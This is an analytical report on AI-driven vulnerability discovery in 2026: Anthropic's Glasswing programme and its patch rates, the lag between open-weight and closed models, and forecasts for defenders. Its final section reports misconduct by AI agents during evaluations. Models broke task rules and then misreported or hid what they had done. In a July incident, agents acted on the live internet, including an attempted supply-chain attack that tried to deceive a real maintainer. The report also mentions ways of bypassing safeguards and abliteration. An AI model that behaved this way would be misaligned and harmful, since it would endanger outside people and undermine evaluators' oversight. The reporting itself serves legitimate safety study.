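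It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the model. Mozilla's engineers had also built new software to direct the search, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Epoch AI examined public records for 21 notable organisations and found that serious vulnerabilities exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But spending on the search had also risen, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

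The data transfer tool curl was a difficult test because its developers had already searched the code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, but only one was real, and it was of low severity. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Epoch AI saw the clear jump in the model's skill at writing exploits, which also helps in finding flaws because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

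If public models could already find many of the flaws, withholding Mythos Preview denied attackers a better tool for turning flaws into working attacks, but it did not hide those flaws from them. Defenders not on Anthropic's list could also have started searching with the models they already had.

### How many flaws have been fixed

Outsiders can measure repair only for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic scans such projects itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic (2026) gives fuller figures on a public dashboard, which covers flaws of every severity:

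| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the reports had gone through outside review. Anthropic skipped that stage for the other 3,225 and sent them directly to maintainers, with a warning that some might be false alarms.

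The security firm VulnCheck gave a much harsher assessment based on Anthropic's ledger, a public list of 7,349 findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not yet marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The rest were duplicates, withdrawn entries and flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported. Between VulnCheck's September and November reviews, Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 new findings, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

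Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's numbers against the dashboard and found that they were accurate but had been partly misread. The dashboard's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. It is therefore the better measure of repair, but 88% of the reported flaws still have no known patch.

VulnCheck also took the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people had found and fixed flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of the company's own findings. The rise therefore shows that Anthropic had listed many flaws more than once, and it is little evidence of who found them first.

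VulnCheck's last complaint was that the flaws hardly mattered to attackers. It traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them. At this year's average rate for all vulnerabilities, about 1.4%, one would expect six. However, the programme aims to have flaws repaired before anyone uses them, so the low count could mean that the flaws were harmless or that maintainers fixed them in time.

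### Why repair is slower than discovery

A model can scan a thousand projects in parallel, but people have to check what it finds. For each finding, an outside firm reproduces the problem and reassesses its severity. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step, and some flaws that it knows to be real have not yet been reported.

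Severity takes time to judge because the models tend to overstate it. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were high or critical. A maintainer who relied on the model's ratings would therefore often work on less serious flaws before more serious ones.

In October Anthropic began offering maintainers a free scanner that sends them reports without human review. Reports no longer wait for a reviewer, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) points out that maintainers now have to check the findings themselves. Many are volunteers who were already struggling with poor AI-written reports from other people. In January curl had ended its rewards for reporting flaws because such reports were overwhelming the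 team, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The maintainer then has to design and test a patch, because a careless one can break the program or leave the flaw exploitable in another way. The model often suggests a patch, but *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026) reports that Anthropic's terms for the scanner warn that the patch may break the code. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it would leave out those that had been waiting longest.

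Installing a patch takes time too. A hospital may need to test an update against its other systems first, and a factory may have to stop a production line. By convention, people who find a flaw keep its details private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes first, so that users have time to update. Neither the dashboard's count of 629 nor VulnCheck's count of 217 measures how many users have updated.

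Companies that own their code can skip several of these stages. Anthropic says that businesses used its scanning product, Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Careful checking also helps. Cornelißen runs a small AI search of open-source projects, and every report includes evidence that somebody has already checked. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The project is too small to show much about how to handle 38,000 findings, but its results suggest that sending fewer and better reports gets a larger share of them fixed.

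### The patch wave

In May 2026 the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to all kinds of software as AI exposed old flaws. The agency's Ollie Whitehouse blamed technical debt, the weaknesses left by years of putting other goals ahead of resilience. In a post quoted by Computer Weekly, he said he expected a "forced correction" across commercial, open-source and online software.

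In July, Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its monthly release, its largest up to that point. Clubic reports that it fixed more than 1,000 in November and even more in October.

The software industry's shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, also grew. By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that another tracker had 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Only about 0.5% of the entries come from Anthropic's own work, so the increase would probably have happened without Glasswing. Some of it comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding older flaws to the records.

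Attackers use only about 1.4% of these flaws, and that share has stayed stable. In June the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams concluded that the number of urgent repairs would stay flat even as the total number of flaws rose. But at a constant 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws would rise with the total, from about 670 for 2025 to about 1,400 for this year. The forum had expected only about 66,000 entries for the whole year.

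Attackers are also moving faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In one case, VulnCheck published flaws in a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigerators, and its decoy systems recorded an attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the details appeared in a public database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March. Owners of equipment that no longer gets patches have to take it off the internet or replace it.

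### The case for the programme

Glasswing's defenders can fairly argue that its public record leaves out much of its benefit, because Anthropic's record does not include flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. These unrecorded fixes may be the most successful part of the programme. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, and one of its releases contained more than five times as many patches as usual. These accounts come from partners and from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

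Some maintainers also value the reports. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Help Net Security that AI reports had been "appalling" 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Only two of the 74 reports received by the encryption project wolfSSL were false. Some of the flaws were serious. One in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge certificates and set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Fixing a flaw like that may prevent more harm than fixing hundreds of minor ones, a difference that a count of fixes doesn't reflect.

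Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, credited the scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious flaws in years. But curl rejected many of Anthropic's other reports. Of the 34 it had published by November, it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity, and not yet assessed nine. Testers Anthropic asked to check 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner called only one invalid. The difference is probably partly because a tester may accept a real bug that a maintainer doesn't consider a security problem.

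VulnCheck has a commercial interest too, because it sells data on vulnerabilities. Its September review disputes how much Glasswing has achieved, but calls AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws.

The programme's weakest assumption was that attackers would stay behind for long enough. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, warned that organisations could no longer safely assume attackers would lag by many months, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The agency pointed to the falling cost of capable models and to researchers who had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. The head start was probably long enough for Mozilla, which repaired its browser within weeks, but it was too short for volunteers who had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them by late May.

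### General release with Claude Fable 5

In its May update, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the system automatically passes some risky questions about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, which answers them instead.

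Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 at the same time, with some of these safeguards removed, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of the price of Mythos Preview. The lower price helps defenders with large amounts of code to scan, but would equally help an attacker who got past the safeguards.

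With Fable 5, Anthropic stopped limiting who could use its strongest class of model and instead limited what most users could do with it. AISI has found that developers' safeguards are becoming stronger but that every system it has examined still has weaknesses. Most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known patch in November, so a failure of those safeguards could cause serious harm. Anthropic could then tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it.

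## Open-weight models and the time defenders have

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), it can no longer enforce its safeguards or recall the model. It also cannot monitor how people use copies on their own servers, or ban those who misuse them. Users can remove the model's trained refusals, for example through abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity that leads a model to refuse.

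Attackers may not need to remove a model's refusals. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 test requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without stating one.

Openness also has benefits, and AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so no data goes back to the developer. It can adapt the model to its work and pay only for computing. No supplier can change or withdraw the model later. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

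Open models can also help defenders during an attack. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

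### AISI's estimate of the lag

The best closed models have so far been better at hacking than the best open ones. AISI measures the lag as the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that performs about as well. Anthropic tried to give defenders this time as a head start with Project Glasswing.

For its July study, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen tasks were at non-expert level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and eight at expert. AISI left out the other 26 tasks in its suite so it could compare the results with those of older models. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network it had used to test Mythos Preview.

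| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

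AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had found in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

AISI gave the network results less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It is also hard to tell why a model stops partway through an attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. If the problem was planning, an attacker might be able to overcome it by directing the model.

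The short-task results are better supported. GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels of difficulty, and both open models matched the same closed models when AISI used its full suite and raised the limit to 50 million tokens. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately on different tasks and also found it similar to Opus 4.6. AISI thought it had probably slightly underrated the open models because it had not optimized its set-up for them.

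The open models were also much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared the models in pairs on short tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI calculated all these figures from the developers' advertised prices. Someone who wants to avoid all monitoring has to run the model privately, which requires powerful hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with data-centre chips.

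### Kimi K3 and the writing of exploits

CAISI had been testing Chinese models since 2025, starting with DeepSeek's. It then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found that the model trailed the leading US models and was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics.

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment on 23 July. Its main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each vulnerability, the model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

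ExploitBench gives models credit for partial progress through 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any program on the target (arbitrary code execution). A model's score is the share of all milestones it reaches across the 41 vulnerabilities. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading US models averaged 76.2%.

Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. With zero successes in 41 tries, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as about 9% at the 95% confidence level, so chance cannot explain a gap this large.

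Kimi K3 came closer to the frontier on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps in AISI's earlier results, which suggests a lag of about five months. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which Opus 4.6 had never done. The two best closed models completed it six and seven times. With one success in ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

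The institutes concluded that Kimi K3, starting from inside the network, could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself. AISI had reached much the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

The assessment's estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is much less certain. CAISI normally combines several benchmarks into one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, enough to raise a 50% chance to 91%. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the tests the institutes could run, so Kimi K3's score on this scale is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

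AISI had planned to run its standard comparison on Kimi K3 once the weights were available. The joint assessment was updated on 12 August, but neither institute appears to have published a fuller test since.

### Turning the lag into a forecast

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, in September 2026, and AISI later found that it could take over a hardened test network. If open-weight models continue to lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent would be available roughly between January and April 2027.

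The NCSC's forecast is less precise. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh cited AISI's reporting for a lag of 4 to 6 months. Help Net Security quotes him as concluding that open models will likely have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's "during 2027". That would still be right if the lag were 14 months, because an open equivalent would then arrive in November 2027. But a firm that reads the forecast as "by the end of 2027" could prepare most of a year too late.

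Defenders cannot spend the whole lag looking for flaws, because they also need time to write and install patches. Suppose a software maker takes two months to find a serious flaw with a new closed model and one month to write a patch, and its customers take another two months to install it. Those five months fit within a seven-month lag, but a four-month lag would leave customers exposed for a month. These durations are illustrative, but many of the open-source flaws described in the previous section have gone unpatched for longer.

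Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes fixes for the Firefox browser before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from those fixes and built exploits that worked against six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. A head start for defenders therefore protects users only once they are running the repaired version. For an open-source project that publishes its changes early, the last few days or weeks before users get the update may be the most dangerous.

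### Whether the lag survives a sudden jump

AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict whether open models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Until then, open and closed models had both been improving fairly steadily, and the lag between them may not stay steady when one group suddenly speeds up.

If time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open models can. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. If open models continued at their old pace, they would need those seven months on top of the usual lag, or 11 to 14 months in all, and would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. If open models also jumped seven months ahead of their trend, they would match it between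 August and November 2026.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. By Z.ai's own measurements, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both on ExploitBench.

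Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview had now reached malicious users. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

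A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be due to chance. But the attempts were presumably ten at each of the same 41 vulnerabilities, so they provide less evidence than 410 separate problems would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in warnings about open models, because it sells closed ones. But its result fits with CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues.

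GLM-5.3 is further behind on broader tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of many cyber benchmarks and found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had found that open models lagged by an average of only four months in general ability since January, so they seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other work.

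The lag may be even longer for long attacks. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen similar progress among closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

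In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model used code it had memorized in training. It could spot a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original, but this would not help it find a flaw that had always been there. Closed models do this too, so the problem makes every model's score less reliable but does not necessarily distort the lag between open and closed models.

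These results suggest that open models matched the April jump in exploit writing within four or five months, but it is unclear whether they did so in other skills. Epoch AI had also seen Mythos Preview's clearest gain in exploit writing. But the results cover only one jump and one open model, which its developer had deliberately trained for this work, so they are limited evidence that the next jump will spread as quickly.

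| Assumed lag | Open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 4–7 months, as in AISI's July study | January–April 2027 | March–June 2027 |
| 6–10 months, as for most of 2025 | March–July 2027 | May–September 2027 |
| 11–14 months, if open models miss a seven-month jump | August–November 2027 | October 2027–January 2028 |

The later dates are more plausible for Astra than they were for Mythos Preview, because Astra's most striking result came from a long attack on a simulated network, the kind of test on which open models have trailed furthest. A firm still has good reason to plan for the earliest dates, since preparing a few months too early would harm it much less than being a few months late.

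Kimi K3 failed to complete a single exploit in July, which suggests that open-weight models had not yet caught up with the frontier, at least in exploit writing. Uren (2026) had written in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that they had already closed the gap. But GLM-5.3 came out only weeks after Kimi K3 failed, so restricting Mythos Preview had gained defenders a few months at most.

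Defenders outside Project Glasswing had even less time, because GLM-5.3 came out about two months after Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's first model of that class for the general public. Measuring the lag from the first announcement therefore overstates how much time firms have if they must wait for general release.

### Cheap mid-tier models

Attackers may not need an open model as good as Astra. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports on XBOW's research into open and closed models below the frontier, including GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. By August, such models could largely complete moderately complex, multi-step tasks that they had struggled with six months earlier.

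Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, described these models as becoming good enough to be worth using, more than as catching up with the frontier. Because they are cheap, a user can give them more time or run them repeatedly, which sometimes lets them outperform a more expensive model.

At the prices in AISI's study, the $85 spent on one Opus run would pay for 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Together, many cheap runs can be more likely to succeed than one expensive run, even if each cheap run rarely succeeds. But if the cheap model always got stuck at the same step, 71 runs would achieve no more than one, which is why Ziegler's threshold matters. Repeated attempts on one company would also give its staff more chances to notice the attack.

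A later test by the evaluation company Vals AI suggests that some cheap models have crossed the threshold. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the company built two simulated business networks and set the models objectives in each. A version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, available only to approved users, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's. The performance gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to break into one company and use it to reach another. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

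Closed models also become mid-tier as newer ones overtake them. GPT-5.5 rivalled Mythos Preview in April, but by August Johnson described it as only near the frontier. In XBOW's tests, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of vulnerabilities, compared with 40% for the older GPT-5. It also did better without a target's source code than GPT-5 did with the code, which outside attackers often don't have. Unlike the developers of open mid-tier models, OpenAI can still block accounts that misuse GPT-5.5.

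The forecast for 2027 therefore matters most to well-defended organisations, which older models would struggle to break into. A small company with poor security has less time, because Kimi K3 could already complete an attack on a similarly weak network in July 2026.

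## When testing goes wrong: rule-breaking models and the July 2026 incident

The comparisons between open and closed models rely on test scores. AISI normally counts a hacking puzzle as solved when the agent retrieves the hidden text, but a study it published on 21 July 2026 showed that agents sometimes tried to get that text by breaking the test's rules, which can make scores wrong. A week later, AISI's security staff discovered that agents in another test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet, which can make the testing itself dangerous.

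### How rule-breaking distorts a score

AISI's puzzles require agents to hack, but only within limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as acting outside a task's scope, or against its explicit rules, to reach the goal by an unintended route. The label does not imply that the model intended to deceive anyone, and AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

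The study tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview 475 times each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). All five tried to break the rules in some runs. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) reports rates from 7.8% (about 37 runs) for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (about 67 runs) for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not break the rules more often. AISI concluded that the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its model.

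Suppose a model breaks the rules as often as GPT-5.4 and has a reported score of 70%. If every run in which it broke the rules counted as a success, those runs would account for 14.1 of the 70 points, or one in five of its successes, and its score within the rules would be about 56%. At Mythos Preview's rate, that score would be about 62%. Two models with the same reported score could therefore be six points apart within the rules, a larger gap than the 2.8 points that separated GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview on AISI's advanced suite in April.

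This is the worst case. Many attempts to cheat fail, and an agent that breaks a rule may still solve the task properly. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for the scores it publishes and knows of no undetected cheating in those results, though reviewers can rule out only the cheating they can recognise.

When reviewers catch a model breaking the rules, they have to decide how to count the run. In the example, counting all the rule-breaking runs as failures gives a score of 56%. Leaving them out gives 65%, because the model solved 56 of every 86 remaining runs. Neither figure shows how the model would have done if it had kept to the rules, and it isn't obvious which one a firm should care about. Some rule-breaking reflects a real ability to attack, since a criminal has no reason to respect the scope of a task, but a shortcut that exists only because the network is a test would be useless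 against a company.

AISI calls its rates lower bounds because it used another language model to search the transcripts, and that monitor may have missed some cases. If, for illustration, the monitor caught 80% of cases, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 17.6%, and a 70% score could fall to as low as 52% when only permitted successes are counted. False alarms would make the reported rates too high, and AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce them.

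Asking the models whether they had broken the rules was an unreliable way to find out. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some called a forbidden action acceptable, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide, because it often contained no mention of the rule-breaking. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

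This checking takes time, and time is short when a government wants results before a model's release. At worst, cheating can invalidate a test completely. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of a test that cheating significantly affected.

The study also describes a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to reach AISI's own test systems that it set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI then strengthened its defences.

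### What happened between 25 and 28 July

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

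In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving the change. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that other people trust and use. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said some actions had limited effects outside the test.

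The rate of nine runs in 43 (21%) is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because the ten runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol according to OpenAI (2026), found and used what an earlier one had left online. The other five models did not behave this way in their 44 runs, but an average of about nine runs each is too few to show that they wouldn't.

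AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days before the monitoring detected it.

AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. A less careful maintainer might have accepted the code, which could have exposed everyone who installed the project's next version.

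### The choices behind the incident

The agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI had given them open internet access so that they could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. Without those tools, an agent might fail for reasons that would not stop a criminal, and AISI might then report the model as safer than it was.

AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, which it can do as a trusted tester. It wanted to measure what the models could do, and a refusal shows little about whether a model could have completed the task. Safeguards can fail, so a government needs to know what a model could do without them.

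Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The test environment separated the agents from AISI's other systems, which none of the agents attacked, but it gave much less protection to people on the open internet.

The instructions also had gaps. OpenAI says that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI had not thought instructions on internet use necessary for models whose developers had trained them to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the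 task properly.

Similar incidents had happened in AI developers' own tests. OpenAI reported that models in its July tests had gained internet access and entered third-party systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline.

### Did the model know that its targets were real?

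In August, AISI could not say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. If the model believed that everyone it dealt with was part of the exercise, the incident would be mainly a failure of test design, but if it knew otherwise, the problem would lie more with the model.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in July, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Several other models, from more than one developer, behaved similarly, though the behaviour was most prominent in Mythos 5.

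Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October. It replayed the run from a particular point in the original transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. By that point the agent had already been failing at the task for some time, so the 83% does not measure how likely the model is to attack an outsider in an ordinary run. The comparison between models is more informative, because the others faced similar conditions and mostly did not attack.

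These results weaken the excuse that the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a test. In July, a model that reasoned this way was targeting a real maintainer.

Newer models may not follow rules any better. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Companies recreate some of the conditions of the July test when they give an agent a difficult job, broad access and little supervision, although AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

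### Disclosure, pause and repair

AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alarm. By then it had told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

The pause lasted until about the end of September. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluations. In what it called a first phase of work, supported by the NCSC, AISI had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. In its December test on a hardened network, AISI ran agents without internet access.

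The pause disadvantaged defenders, because GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra both came out during it and firms had reason to want an official measurement of each. The pause may also help explain why AISI did not follow up its preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, although AISI has not given that as the reason.

Outside review is the weakest part of the response. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review and that the two were still settling the scope. AISI's list of publications up to 26 October does not include one, and METR does not appear to have published any findings since. Anthropic described AISI's October study as independent. It was independent of Anthropic, but AISI had designed and run the test, and the study examined the model's behaviour more than AISI's own decisions.

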